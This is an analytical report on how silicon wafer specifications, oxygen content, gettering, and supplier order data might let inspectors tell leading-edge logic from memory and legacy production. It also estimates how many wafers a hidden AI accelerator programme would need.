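Suppose an epitaxial layer adds $25 to the price of a blank wafer, and a processed leading-edge wafer is worth $15,000 and holds 60 large chips (all estimates). Each chip is then worth $250, so the layer pays for itself if it saves one chip for every ten wafers. On a legacy wafer worth $2,500 with 900 small chips, it would have to save nine chips.

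Memory makers gain less from an epitaxial layer because they can repair many faulty cells with spare ones. They can also buy polished wafers with almost no pits, cut from slowly pulled crystals. GlobalWafers recommends these wafers in its guide to memory applications, partly because they cost less, and describes the insulating oxide grown on them as similar in quality to oxide grown on an epitaxial layer. Parts of the guide date from the early 2000s, and GlobalWafers sells the wafers, but the guide matches the pattern that SEMI and Siltronic describe today.

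### Exceptions to the epitaxial and polished divide

Some memory makers have used epitaxial wafers. In the early 1980s, the first versions of the TMS 4164, a 64-kilobit DRAM chip, included one that was sensitive to certain data patterns and had to refresh its cells more often than intended. *Improvement in MOS VLSI Device Characteristics Built on Epitaxial Silicon* (1983) attributes significant improvements to p/p+ epitaxial wafers, which reduced interference through the silicon. DRAM makers have also used wafers annealed in hydrogen or argon.

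HBM is the exception that matters most for AI. Okmetic lists HBM as a use for its 300 mm p/p+ wafers, although SEMI associates HBM with polished wafers. HBM makers may use p/p+ wafers because they grind each chip down to a few tens of micrometres before stacking it, which can introduce metal and also removes the deep silicon that would normally trap metal. In p/p+ wafers, the heavily boron-doped silicon just under the epitaxial layer attracts iron and copper directly, and GlobalWafers suggests these wafers for contamination from back-side grinding. Some makers of the newest HBM also build the bottom chip of the stack with a logic process, so that chip probably starts from a logic maker's wafer.

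Many buyers outside leading-edge logic also order epitaxial wafers, as the following table shows. Its entries are descriptions from suppliers or the industry, not published limits.

| Product | Typical wafer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | p/p−, with nitrogen in the substrate | Shin-Etsu Handotai |
| Microprocessors of the 110- to 90-nanometre generations | p/p+ | SUMCO |
| Microcontrollers, NOR flash (used to store program code) and power-management chips | p/p− | Okmetic |
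| Image sensors | p/p+, or an n-type layer on a p+ wafer | Okmetic |
| Power transistors | n-type layer on a very heavily doped n-type wafer | Okmetic |
| DRAM and flash | Polished or annealed, sometimes p/p+ | GlobalWafers |
| HBM | Polished, sometimes p/p+ | SEMI, Okmetic |

Power devices are the easiest to recognise. Their layers are often much thicker than those for logic, because a thicker layer withstands a higher voltage. Many are also n-type. An inspector who sees an order for 50-micrometre n-type layers can be fairly sure the wafers are not for processors. Image sensors are harder to distinguish from older logic and some HBM, since all of them can use p/p+ wafers.

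The p/p− wafers are the difficult case, because ordinary microcontrollers use the same basic structure as AI processors. If every fab at 7 nanometres and below orders p/p− wafers, along with half of the 300 mm fabs that make neither advanced logic nor memory, these fabs account for about 35% of 300 mm production on the 2026 capacity estimates. If they also make up a similar share of wafer buyers, and every hidden AI chip producer orders p/p− wafers, such an order would multiply the odds of hidden production by about 2.9, raising a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 350. A p/p− order is stronger evidence than an order for pit-free wafers, mainly because it excludes most memory makers.

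### Where the oxygen comes from and how to count it

Inspectors can also compare the oxygen content of the crystal below the layer. The oxygen comes from the quartz (silicon dioxide) crucible, which slowly dissolves into the molten silicon it holds. Most of it escapes from the surface as silicon monoxide gas, but a small share enters the growing crystal. Suppliers control this share by changing the crucible's rotation and the flow of argon over the melt, and for large crystals they often use a magnetic field to slow the currents in the melt.

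A reading of one part per million atomic (ppma) means one interstitial oxygen atom for every million silicon atoms. Silicon has about 5 × 10²² atoms per cubic centimetre, so 10 ppma is 5 × 10¹⁷ oxygen atoms per cubic centimetre.

Laboratories usually measure oxygen by shining infrared light through the wafer. Bonds between oxygen and silicon absorb light at a wavelength of about 9 micrometres, so more oxygen means stronger absorption. *Standard Test Method for Interstitial Atomic Oxygen Content of Silicon* (2002), from the American standards body ASTM, has the laboratory compare the sample with an oxygen-free piece of silicon of nearly the same thickness, because silicon itself absorbs light near that wavelength. The laboratory then multiplies the absorption coefficient by a calibration factor to get the oxygen concentration.

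The industry has used several calibration factors. According to NIST, ASTM adopted three between 1964 and 1980, and Japan's electronics industry association, JEIDA, later adopted another. The largest was nearly twice the smallest. Researchers working independently then obtained values close to 6. For example, Abe and Gotoh's *Determination of Oxygen Concentration in Silicon by Infrared Absorption* (1983) reported 6.0, based on comparing infrared readings with a direct count of the oxygen. A large international experiment produced the factor now called IOC-88. German standards switched to it in 1995 and Japanese standards in 2000, according to ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Interstitial Atomic Oxygen Content of Silicon* (2000).

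The table applies four of the published factors to the same wafer, which has an absorption coefficient of 2.0 per centimetre.

| Calibration factor | ppma for each unit of absorption | Oxygen reading (ppma) |
|---|---|---|
| Old ASTM, 1970 to 1980 | 9.63 | 19.3 |
| New ASTM, from 1980, and old German standard | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Old JEIDA | 6.06 | 12.1 |
| IOC-88 | 6.28 | 12.6 |

This is a practical problem for inspectors because old conversion factors are still in use. SEMI's *Guide to Conversion Factors for Interstitial Oxygen in Silicon* (2011) noted that many remained common, and *Silicon Wafer*, a catalogue page from the Japanese supplier Carlit, still uses the old ASTM scale. It lists an oxygen range of 10 to 18 × 10¹⁷ atoms per cubic centimetre, which is 20 to 36 ppma on that scale but only 13 to 23 ppma under IOC-88. An inspector who missed the label would overestimate the oxygen in Carlit's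 wafers by about 50%.

Heavily doped wafers need a different test because their free charges absorb too much infrared light. ASTM's 2002 method is unsuitable for most instruments when p-type silicon has a resistivity below 0.5 ohm-centimetres, and a p+ wafer's resistivity is far lower. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Measuring Oxygen Concentration in Heavily Doped Silicon Substrates* instead uses a beam of ions to knock atoms out of the sample and a mass spectrometer to count them. Inspectors could therefore check a p/p− wafer without damaging it, but would have to destroy part of a p/p+ wafer.

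### Strength, gettering and damage

Dissolved oxygen makes a wafer stronger. When a furnace heats a wafer unevenly, the hotter parts expand more and put the crystal under stress. Planes of atoms can then slide over one another, a fault called slip, which occurs when line defects called dislocations move through the crystal. Oxygen atoms gather along the dislocations and hold them in place. Float-zone silicon has too little oxygen for this, so it slips more easily.

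Oxygen can also protect the chip from metals. At 1,000 °C, silicon can hold only about 2 ppma of dissolved oxygen (an estimate), so in a wafer with 12 ppma, most of the oxygen will leave solution if it has enough time and form small particles of silicon oxide, the main kind of bulk micro-defect (BMD). Metals such as iron, copper and nickel diffuse quickly through hot silicon and settle on the BMDs as the wafer cools, a process called gettering. If the BMDs are deep in the wafer, the metals end up away from the transistors.

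Too many BMDs, or BMDs in the wrong place, do harm. Silicon oxide takes up about twice the space of the silicon it replaces, so a growing BMD strains the crystal and can create new dislocations. BMDs also use up the dissolved oxygen that holds existing dislocations in place. The wafer then slips and warps more easily, which makes it harder to align one layer of the chip with the next. A BMD near the surface can cause current to leak from a transistor or a memory cell.

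Chipmakers therefore want BMDs in the middle of the wafer and a clean region, called the denuded zone, near the surface. *An Intrinsic Gettering Process to Improve Minority Carrier Lifetimes* (1984) describes a four-step heat treatment before epitaxy that produced denuded zones 15 to 70 micrometres deep. Electric charges lasted up to a thousand times longer in the epitaxial layers grown on these wafers, a sign of much less metal contamination.

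### Boron, nitrogen and heat treatment

The same amount of oxygen can lead to very different numbers of BMDs. ASTM (1994) called dissolved oxygen the most important factor in how much precipitation a given heat treatment causes, but the crystal's history and other impurities matter too. As an ingot cools from about 800 to 400 °C, oxygen atoms gather into tiny clusters that may later grow into BMDs. According to GlobalWafers, BMD density could vary about 100,000-fold within a single crystal, even when its oxygen content was well controlled.

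Heavy boron doping encourages oxygen precipitation. Boron atoms are smaller than silicon atoms, which helps relieve the strain around an oxygen cluster. The clusters therefore form more readily and survive more heat, so a p+ wafer may produce enough BMDs without special treatment.

GlobalWafers says that short treatments above about 950 °C can dissolve the oxygen clusters left from crystal growth, and suppliers grow epitaxial layers at higher temperatures than that. Shin-Etsu Handotai says this is why standard p/p− wafers without nitrogen in the substrate typically getter metals poorly. Adding nitrogen to the crystal produces clusters that survive epitaxy and also makes the wafer more resistant to slip.

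Suppliers can also control BMDs with heat alone. GlobalWafers sells a treatment called Magic Denuded Zone, in which a lamp heats the wafer to about 1,200 °C for a few seconds and creates vacancies throughout the crystal. The supplier then cools the wafer faster than 20 °C per second. Vacancies within about 80 micrometres of the surface escape, but those in the middle remain trapped. The trapped vacancies provide the extra room that oxygen particles need to grow, so BMDs form much more readily in the middle of the wafer.

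GlobalWafers says the result depends very little on the oxygen content, so buyers do not need tight oxygen limits. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, two fabs could order wafers with quite different oxygen contents and get nearly the same gettering. Very rapid heating above 900 °C in the wafer's first step at the fab can undermine the treatment by releasing the vacancies before they take effect.

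An annealed wafer combines several of these effects. The supplier heats a nitrogen-doped wafer in argon long enough for oxygen to escape from near the surface. The oxide lining of the voids there dissolves, and the voids shrink and disappear. Deeper voids keep their lining and survive. GlobalWafers lists its argon-annealed wafers in its catalogue as having a denuded zone at least 20 micrometres deep, with at least 5 × 10⁸ BMDs per cubic centimetre below it. It markets them for advanced logic-type processes as a cheaper alternative to epitaxial wafers.

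### Why modern logic needs gettering from the start

Older chip processes formed BMDs without much help from the wafer supplier. Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, described an experiment that simulated the heating steps used to make a 64-megabit DRAM chip, a product of the 1990s. The heating took 23 hours at temperatures between 750 and 1,100 °C, which gave oxygen clusters time to form and grow.

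Leading-edge logic gets much less heat, because long heating would spread the dopants and blur the tiny transistors. Some steps exceed 1,000 °C, but they last about a second or, with a laser, about a millisecond. At 1,000 °C, an oxygen atom diffuses about 8 micrometres in 16 hours but only about 35 nanometres in one second (both estimates). BMDs at a density of 5 × 10⁸ per cubic centimetre are about 13 micrometres apart, so not much of the oxygen between them can reach them during a one-second step.

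Metals also diffuse more slowly at lower processing temperatures. In ten minutes, an iron atom diffuses about 140 micrometres at 700 °C but only about 25 at 400 °C (both figures are estimates). A modern fab therefore benefits from wafers that already contain BMDs or durable clusters, preferably close to the transistors. GlobalWafers advertises its annealed wafers for processes with little heating because they can trap metals from the start.

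A minimum BMD density or a nitrogen requirement in a wafer order may thus be a better clue to a modern logic process than the oxygen limit. But it would not be unique to logic, because image-sensor makers also need very good gettering. A little metal can create a bright dot in every photograph, and Okmetic advertises wafers with controlled BMDs for both markets. And a logic maker with an exceptionally clean fab might decide that it needs little gettering.

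### How far the ranges overlap

Suppliers publish few oxygen and BMD limits for particular products, so the next table combines the published figures with estimates. The experiment's oxygen values are presumably on one of the later scales, since they would be unusually low on the old ASTM scale.

| Wafer | Oxygen (ppma) | BMDs per cubic centimetre | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlit's wafers, mostly 150 mm and smaller | 13 to 23, converted to IOC-88 | Not listed | Supplier's catalogue value |
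| Wafers in Semiconductor Digest's DRAM experiment | 11.5 to 12.5 ("low") and 14 to 15 ("high") | Not listed | Experimental samples |
| GlobalWafers' argon-annealed wafers | Not listed | At least 5 × 10⁸ | Supplier's catalogue value |
| 300 mm polished wafers for memory | 8 to 15 | 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ after heating | Estimate |
| 300 mm p/p− wafers for logic | 8 to 15 | 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ after heating | Estimate |
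| Float-zone wafers for high-voltage devices | Below 0.2 | Almost none | Estimate |

An order for 14 ppma could come from any buyer in the table except the maker of high-voltage devices. Even the experiment's "low" and "high" oxygen groups differ by only about 20%, which is less than the error from confusing the old ASTM scale with IOC-88. Suppliers also use similar methods for polished and epitaxial wafers. SUMCO, for instance, advertises engineered BMDs in polished wafers and in the substrates of epitaxial ones.

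Extremely low oxygen is more informative, since it suggests power or radio devices and makes leading-edge logic unlikely. BMD densities are harder for inspectors to check. SEMI has a method for counting BMDs under a microscope, but it requires etching the sample, which destroys it. A draft guide to using scattered laser light to count them in annealed wafers failed its ballot in December 2025, and the task force planned to submit a new version in 2026.

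## Telling logic, memory and legacy orders apart

Several limits on a wafer order, read together, might identify leading-edge logic, though no single limit does. The next table combines them for six kinds of chip. "Published" means a supplier or industry body has publicly described the requirement, which is weaker than a limit in a standard. "Inferred" means the entry is an estimate from physics, patents or old roadmap forecasts. The middle range for oxygen is roughly 8 to 15 ppma.

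| Product | Diameter | Layer | Flatness class | Defect class | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | 300 mm (published) | Epitaxial, mostly p/p− (published) | Tightest, above all near the edge (inferred) | Nearly pit-free, fewest particles (inferred) | Middle range, often with added nitrogen (inferred) |
| DRAM and HBM | 300 mm (published) | Polished, sometimes p/p+ (published) | Tight (inferred) | Nearly pit-free (published) | Middle range (inferred) |
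| NAND flash | 300 mm (published) | Polished or annealed (published) | Moderate, tighter for bonded designs (inferred) | Unknown | Middle range (inferred) |
| Legacy logic | 200 or 300 mm (published) | Polished or p/p− epitaxial (published) | Moderate (inferred) | Moderate (inferred) | Middle range (inferred) |
| Image sensors | 200 or 300 mm (published) | Epitaxial, p/p+ or n-type on p+ (published) | Tight where the maker bonds wafers (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
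| Power chips | 200 or 300 mm (published) | Thick n-type epitaxial, or none on float-zone silicon (published) | Loose (inferred) | Few pits (inferred) | Very low in float-zone silicon (inferred) |

Every entry for diameter and layer is published, but only one of the 18 entries in the other three columns is. Inspectors who can't see contracts could therefore sort orders by diameter and layer with some confidence, but by little else.

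### Advanced logic and memory

The epitaxial layer is the main difference between logic and memory wafers. Both kinds of chipmaker order 300 mm wafers with flat, nearly pit-free surfaces, and the ranges of oxygen content they specify overlap.

Suppliers can see demand for polished and epitaxial wafers move separately. At SUMCO's results briefing in February 2026, according to Stock Alarm's transcript, managers said that higher sales had added little to profit because the mix had shifted toward polished wafers, which earn slightly less than epitaxial ones. Mayuki Hashimoto, then the company's chairman, also reported a pickup in AI-related demand, particularly for memory. This fits the usual pattern of memory makers buying polished wafers, although SUMCO did not say that they had bought the extra ones.

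Polished wafers have other buyers too. Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026) reports that bonding and advanced packaging continued to support demand for 300 mm polished wafers, and some of those buyers may be logic makers. With backside power delivery, each device wafer needs a carrier wafer that stays attached to it, so a fab using this process might buy about one polished wafer for every epitaxial one (an inference). A jump in a logic maker's polished orders could therefore mean that it has adopted backside power delivery rather than started making memory. Samsung makes both logic and memory, so inspectors would have to trace its deliveries to particular production lines.

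Wafer orders probably don't reveal whether a memory maker is producing HBM or ordinary DRAM. In November 2025 Hashimoto said that SUMCO had obtained certification for HBM, according to Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025). HBM makers may therefore approve suppliers separately, but that doesn't show that they set different specification limits. By February he was saying that memory makers had moved fab capacity from ordinary DRAM to HBM and from NAND to DRAM, which suggests that the wafers differ little.

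NAND makers that bond memory cells to a separate wafer of control circuits may need higher-grade wafers than other NAND makers. Hashimoto said SUMCO had once thought this kind of stacking fairly easy, but it had proved challenging and required "relatively advanced wafers". An inspector who treated every order for polished wafers with demanding specifications as a sign of HBM could therefore also flag NAND makers.

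### Advanced logic and legacy logic

Many legacy fabs also buy 300 mm epitaxial wafers, often with the same p/p− structure. Only tighter geometry and defect limits distinguish leading-edge fabs' orders from theirs, and companies keep those limits secret.

The best evidence that the two grades differ comes from how suppliers make them. Hashimoto said in November 2025 that wafers for 28- or 40-nanometre chips are very different to produce from leading-edge ones. He said that conventional equipment could not make wafers for AI logic, and that some suppliers could serve only the mature processes. SUMCO has an interest in presenting its most expensive product as hard to copy, but its spending suggests that the difference is real.

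Part of that money comes from the Japanese government, which already uses a wafer grade in an official document. *供給確保計画の概要* (2026), a one-page summary of a supply plan from Japan's economy ministry (METI), names the product as "300 mm high-precision silicon wafers". SUMCO will convert existing lines to make them. This will cost 58 billion yen, of which the state will pay up to 19.3 billion. The plan lists two finishing lines, with capacities of 125,000 and 94,000 wafers a month, that should start supplying wafers in March 2031. It sets no flatness or defect limit for "high-precision", so the term would not help an inspector judge a wafer, but the plan does show that a government can keep track of the lines that make a grade.

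This suggests that inspectors could get around the secrecy of contracts by asking which of the supplier's production lines made a wafer, rather than what limits the buyer had set. If Hashimoto is right, a wafer from an old line is unsuitable for leading-edge logic. But a wafer from a new line could go to any buyer, because a supplier with spare capacity may well fill legacy orders on its best equipment. SUMCO expected its new plant to fill up first while its older plants ran below capacity.

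A change of wafer grade at a known site would also be informative. According to Hashimoto, TSMC planned to make 12-, 16- or 28-nanometre chips at an additional plant in Kumamoto, Japan, but later chose 3-nanometre chips. TSMC announced this change. If a fab that had declared only legacy production made the same switch in secret, its wafer orders might change before it shipped any chips, unless it kept using the old grade.

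Total sales of epitaxial wafers would not reveal such a switch, because they include sales to legacy buyers. SEMI (2025) reported weak epitaxial shipments in the third quarter of 2025, although demand from advanced logic had helped raise wafer shipments over the first nine months of the year. The most likely explanation is that legacy logic makers were using up wafers they already had.

Wafer orders for image sensors and power chips are easier to tell apart from orders for leading-edge logic, because the epitaxial layers usually differ. But wafer diameter rules out these orders less reliably than it used to. Hashimoto named image sensors and the high-voltage switches in cars among the products moving from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers.

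### Accelerators and other advanced processors

An AI accelerator's logic chip and a phone processor made on the same process may well start from identical wafers. The fab determines which chip a wafer will become only after delivery, when it loads a mask (the plate that carries the circuit pattern) into the scanner. TSMC makes accelerators for Nvidia and phone processors for Apple, but it buys the wafers itself, so the order need not name either company.

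SUMCO's own estimates do not separate AI accelerators from phone and laptop processors either. In November 2025 an analyst asked its chairman, Hashimoto, how much of the company's 300 mm revenue came from AI. He gave rough figures for the whole market: 200,000 to 250,000 wafers a month for AI-related HBM and about 500,000 for logic at 5 nanometres and finer, a category that includes phone and laptop processors. He put total leading-edge demand at 600,000 to 700,000 wafers a month, slightly less than the sum of the two, and said it accounted for around 20% of SUMCO's 300 mm revenue. If SUMCO sold a separate grade of wafer for accelerators, Hashimoto could presumably have given a figure for it.

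Most wafers of this class may nevertheless go into data centres. Three months earlier, Hashimoto had said that servers used the vast majority of logic wafers at 7 nanometres and finer, and that this use was growing by about 16% a year (*Q2 2025 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). That share seems high, given how many phone processors TSMC makes on these processes. Even if it is correct, servers also contain ordinary central processors and network chips, so it is little help in judging whether any one order is for AI chips.

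Suppose inspectors could read every column of the combined table and identify orders for leading-edge logic without error. Based on SEMI's forecasts for 2026, leading-edge logic accounts for about 12% of 300 mm capacity. If 12% of buyers order wafers of this grade, and every hidden AI chip producer is among them, such an order multiplies the odds that the buyer is a hidden producer by about 8. A prior probability of 1 in 1,000 would rise to about 1 in 120.

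The true share of buyers is probably much smaller than 12%, because a few very large companies do most of this work. In February 2026 Hashimoto counted only two companies making leading-edge chips, though his count evidently leaves out China's SMIC. An unfamiliar company that ordered this grade in volume would stand out for that reason alone, but the grade would reveal nothing new about a known buyer such as TSMC.

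### How suppliers already sort demand

Wafer companies report their markets in roughly the categories an inspectorate would want. In August 2025 Hashimoto said that wafers for logic at 7 nanometres and finer were "on fire", while stocks of wafers for 28 and 40 nanometres showed no sign of recovery. He added that very few customers could make the advanced chips. In February 2026 SEMI described the same split as a two-track market. It linked stricter requirements for wafer quality and consistency to the move to processes below 3 nanometres.

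Prices might help inspectors check what grade a buyer received. Hashimoto attributed the 20% revenue share partly to SUMCO's very high share of the logic market and partly to high prices. Suppose SUMCO sells 1.6 million 300 mm wafers a month, of which 260,000, or 16%, are leading-edge. For these to bring in 20% of revenue, each must sell for about 1.3 times the price of the others. If only 195,000 are leading-edge, the ratio is 1.8. SUMCO publishes neither number, but inspectors with access to invoices could see the prices directly. They could then ask a buyer to explain why it paid a leading-edge price for wafers labelled as legacy grade.

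The public market figures are much less detailed. SEMI's quarterly totals combine the area of wafers of every diameter and grade. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from SEMI's April and July releases, and the third-quarter total comes from Evertiq. The last column converts each total into the equivalent number of 300 mm wafers.

| Quarter | Shipments (million square inches) | Equivalent 300 mm wafers a month (millions) |
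|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 3,313 | 10.1 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 3,437 | 10.5 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 3,275 | 10.0 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 3,573 | 10.9 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,756 | 11.4 |

Between the last two quarters, shipments rose by the equivalent of about 560,000 wafers a month, which is more than Hashimoto's estimate for all logic at 5 nanometres and finer in November 2025. A new buyer would not be noticeable in ordinary growth of this size, so inspectors would need to see individual orders.

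The market has grown faster than the industry expected. In October 2025, SEMI (2025) forecast that shipments would reach a record 15,485 million square inches in 2028. Four quarters at the latest rate would total about 15,000 million. Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that the company's 300 mm shipments were its highest ever and that it expected to use its full capacity in the fourth quarter. By 12 November, SUMCO saw supply becoming tight, according to Morningstar's *3436*, an analyst's page on the company.

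When wafers are scarce, a new customer is more visible to the supplier because it has to compete with established ones for a share of output. But shortages also make detection harder by giving ordinary chipmakers a reason to order more than they need. Quartr notes that some of SUMCO's customers were already adding to their stocks because they worried about supply.

### What blurs the record

Long-term contracts are one reason purchases do not match production. Chipmakers signed many of them when wafers were scarce, and then demand for legacy chips fell short. According to Hashimoto, the contracts fixed a total volume but not the split between legacy and leading-edge wafers, because nobody knew what it would be. Leading-edge wafers were in short supply, so customers had to make up their totals with legacy ones. Some rented warehouses to store them.

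A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month but has contracted to buy 115,000 will have 360,000 spare wafers after two years. An inspector who compared its orders with its wafer starts would find 15,000 wafers missing every month and might suspect a hidden production line, when the wafers were in a warehouse. The spare wafers could also supply a real hidden line for months without any new order, so inspectors would have to count the stock repeatedly.

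This has been less of a problem for leading-edge grades. *Sumco Corporation*, another transcript of a company briefing, records that customers with long-term contracts held almost no leading-edge wafers in stock. Purchases of that grade should therefore have tracked use quite closely, at least until customers began building up stocks in 2026.

In November 2025 Hashimoto expected the existing contracts to run until 2027 or 2028. The contracts that replace them could specify volumes by grade, which would give inspectors a much better record, but it is unclear how soon any will be signed. Quartr's *GlobalWafers (6488) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) describes GlobalWafers' long-term agreements as expanding. But Morningstar reports that wafer producers ruled out new long-term agreements in the near future, and that SUMCO considered prices too low to justify them.

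Timing causes smaller errors. SUMCO counts a sale when the goods arrive, and Hashimoto said that delays at sea could easily move 1 to 2 billion yen of sales, out of about 100 billion, from one quarter to another. He also suspected that some companies had held back 300 mm sales in March 2025 to make the next financial year start well. An inspector who compared one quarter's shipments with the same quarter's deliveries would find gaps caused only by timing.

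The term "leading edge" has no fixed meaning either. GuruFocus' *Q3 2024 Sumco Corp Earnings Presentation Transcript* shows SUMCO applying it to 7 nanometres and finer, but a year later Hashimoto's market estimate started at 5 nanometres. SEMI forecast 2025 capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 982,000 wafers a month, about twice Hashimoto's figure for 5 nanometres and finer. Some of that gap may be idle capacity or Chinese production, but much of it probably comes from the difference in definition. SUMCO's category also includes HBM, so it mixes epitaxial wafers with polished ones. An agreement that required suppliers to report "leading-edge" sales would have to define the term by measurable properties of the wafer, or each company would report something different.

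China is the largest gap in the data. Hashimoto said in August 2025 that the market statistics did not include Chinese data, and that Chinese memory makers mostly used wafers made in China. He could only infer that their consumption was growing. The statistics would also miss a Chinese logic maker's purchases from a domestic supplier, whatever grade of wafer it ordered.

Company accounts provide limited evidence. *China's silicon wafer makers report profit gains of varying quality* (Hsiao, 2026) covers seven Chinese producers, two of which make solar wafers. Several of the others moved from losses to reported profits in the first half of 2026, but the share that came from their core business rather than one-off items varied widely. Profits are therefore a poor guide even to how many wafers these companies sold, and they do not show the grade. To learn the grade, inspectors would need access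 to the order books of Chinese suppliers and of SUMCO and its foreign rivals.

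## How many wafers a hidden AI chip programme would need

Inspectors with access to every supplier's order book would still need to know how large an order to look for. As an example, a hidden programme might make a million accelerators a year, each with two logic chips of about 800 mm². Koopmanschap and Barten trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far to the companies that own them. They think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. The hidden programme would double that number within a year.

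### Logic wafers

A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 chips of this size. Assuming 70% of them work, each wafer gives about 42 good chips. To get two million good chips a year, the programme would need about 48,000 wafers, or 4,000 a month.

Rubin, Nvidia's new accelerator for 2026, has two logic chips of around 800 mm² each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. Nvidia does not publish Rubin's yields, so the closest substitutes are estimates for the B200, an earlier Nvidia accelerator with two chips of similar size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that 40 to 70% of B200 logic chips work, most likely 60%. It also estimates that 65 to 95% of accelerators survive packaging. A failed package wastes both its logic chips and its memory.

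In separate notes on chip components, Epoch AI sets out a formula that includes both losses. For an accelerator with two logic chips it becomes

wafers = 2 × accelerators / (positions per wafer × chip yield × packaging yield)

If the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, as Epoch AI assumes, a wafer has room for about 62 chips. With a chip yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 80%, the middle of the B200 range, each wafer supplies 62 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 29.8 chips for finished accelerators. Making a million accelerators a year takes 67,000 wafers, or 5,600 a month. The requirement is 4,000 wafers a month at the highest yields in the ranges and 10,300 at the lowest, so the simple calculation was close to the best case.

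Epoch AI's totals for 2025 imply roughly 57,000 logic wafers for every million accelerators Nvidia sold. The match is only approximate because some of those accelerators had only one logic chip and some of the wafers went into unsold stock. Packaging yields improved during 2025, so an 80% yield looks pessimistic for TSMC, though perhaps not for a secret plant.

A programme making 100,000 accelerators a year would need about 560 logic wafers a month. Some researchers are concerned about much smaller programmes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months. Ten thousand accelerators would need about 670 logic wafers in total, which would fit in 27 standard 25-wafer boxes.

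A producer without TSMC's processes would need many more wafers. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. At the same defect density, the yield formula implies that only 12% of 800 mm² chips would work. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites industry sources who said that about 75% of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators survived packaging. On these figures, a million accelerators with two 800 mm² chips each would take about 29,000 logic wafers a month. Replacing each large chip with two 400 mm² chips would reduce this to about 9,200, because 35% of the smaller chips would work. Huawei has already moved to smaller chips, using two of about 400 mm² in its Ascend 950, compared with two of about 665 mm² in the 910C.

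The number of accelerators is also a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 imply that Nvidia's average accelerator has the computing power of 3.9 of its older H100s, while an Ascend 950 has about half that of one H100. Matching 100,000 of Nvidia's accelerators would therefore take about 780,000 Ascend 950s and, with the assumed yields, 3,600 logic wafers a month instead of 560. Keeping a country on older processes would make a hidden programme of a given computing power easier to notice in its wafer orders.

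### Memory, base chips and interposers

An accelerator contains much more memory silicon than logic silicon. Rubin has room for eight HBM stacks, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. SemiAnalysis describes Samsung's version of the latest HBM as a 36 GB stack with twelve DRAM layers, so eight stacks contain 96 DRAM chips. If each chip fills the 11 by 11 mm footprint that Epoch AI uses for a stack, their combined area is about 11,600 mm², seven times that of the two logic chips.

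HBM needs so much silicon partly because its vertical connections take up space. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) gives a density of 0.16 gigabits per mm² for SK Hynix's HBM3, against 0.296 for one of its ordinary DRAM chips. At the HBM3 density, eight 36 GB stacks would need 14,400 mm². The smaller estimate of 11,600 mm² is plausible for a newer, denser generation.

About 500 of these DRAM chips fit on a wafer. Patel and colleagues say that yields are much lower for HBM than for conventional memory wafers, but give no exact figure, so we assume that 70% of the chips work. Their illustration of stacking losses uses a 99% success rate for each layer. At that rate, about 89% of twelve-layer stacks would survive.

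With a packaging yield of 80%, the programme would have to assemble 1.25 million accelerators to get a million working ones, which would take 10 million good memory stacks. To produce those, the memory maker would have to start about 11.3 million stacks, using 135 million working DRAM chips. At 350 working chips per wafer, that comes to 387,000 wafers a year, or 32,000 a month. The programme would need nearly six times as many wafers for DRAM as for its logic chips.

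This estimate may be too high. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026 and to use 52% of the world's HBM. At 32,000 wafers a month per million accelerators, world HBM production would take about 365,000 wafers a month. SUMCO's chairman put the figure at 200,000 to 250,000 in November 2025. Growth since then could explain much of the gap, but so could better yields than those assumed here.

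Each stack also has a base chip, which connects the DRAM to the rest of the package. Design & Reuse, a trade site, reports that makers of HBM4, the latest generation, have moved this chip to logic processes. Samsung uses its own 4-nanometre process, and SK Hynix uses a 12-nanometre process at TSMC. Assuming the base chip has the same footprint as the stack and 90% of base chips work, the programme needs about 2,100 wafers a month for them. These wafers would increase the programme's demand for leading-edge logic wafers by more than a third if it used Samsung's design, but not if it used SK Hynix's, because the 12-nanometre process is not leading-edge.

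The logic chips and memory stacks cover about 2,570 mm², so they might need an interposer of an estimated 2,800 mm². About a dozen of these fit on a wafer. If each interposer is a single slab of silicon, the programme needs 8,700 wafers a month for them, more than for its logic chips. Nvidia's recent accelerators would need far fewer, because TSMC packages them with small silicon bridges inside a mostly organic interposer.

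The table gives the estimates in wafers a month. The ranges use the B200's logic and packaging yields and an assumed DRAM chip yield of 50 to 80%.

| Part | Likely wafer | A million accelerators a year | Range | 100,000 accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic chips | Epitaxial | 5,600 | 4,000 to 10,300 | 560 |
| DRAM chips in HBM | Polished, sometimes p/p+ | 32,000 | 24,000 to 56,000 | 3,200 |
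| HBM base chips | Probably epitaxial | 2,100 | 1,800 to 2,600 | 210 |
| Interposers, if all silicon | Polished | 8,700 | 7,300 to 10,700 | 870 |
| Total | | 48,400 | 37,000 to 80,000 | 4,840 |

Real purchases would be somewhat larger, since the table leaves out test wafers and wafers scrapped during processing.

The memory wafers may never appear in the programme's own orders. According to Epoch AI, Huawei stockpiled roughly 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, before American export controls took effect. At eight stacks each, that would have been enough for about 1.6 million accelerators before packaging losses. Huawei also designed one version of the Ascend 950 to work without HBM. That version probably uses memory similar to the DRAM in phones and laptops, so the wafers for its memory would look like those used for ordinary DRAM.

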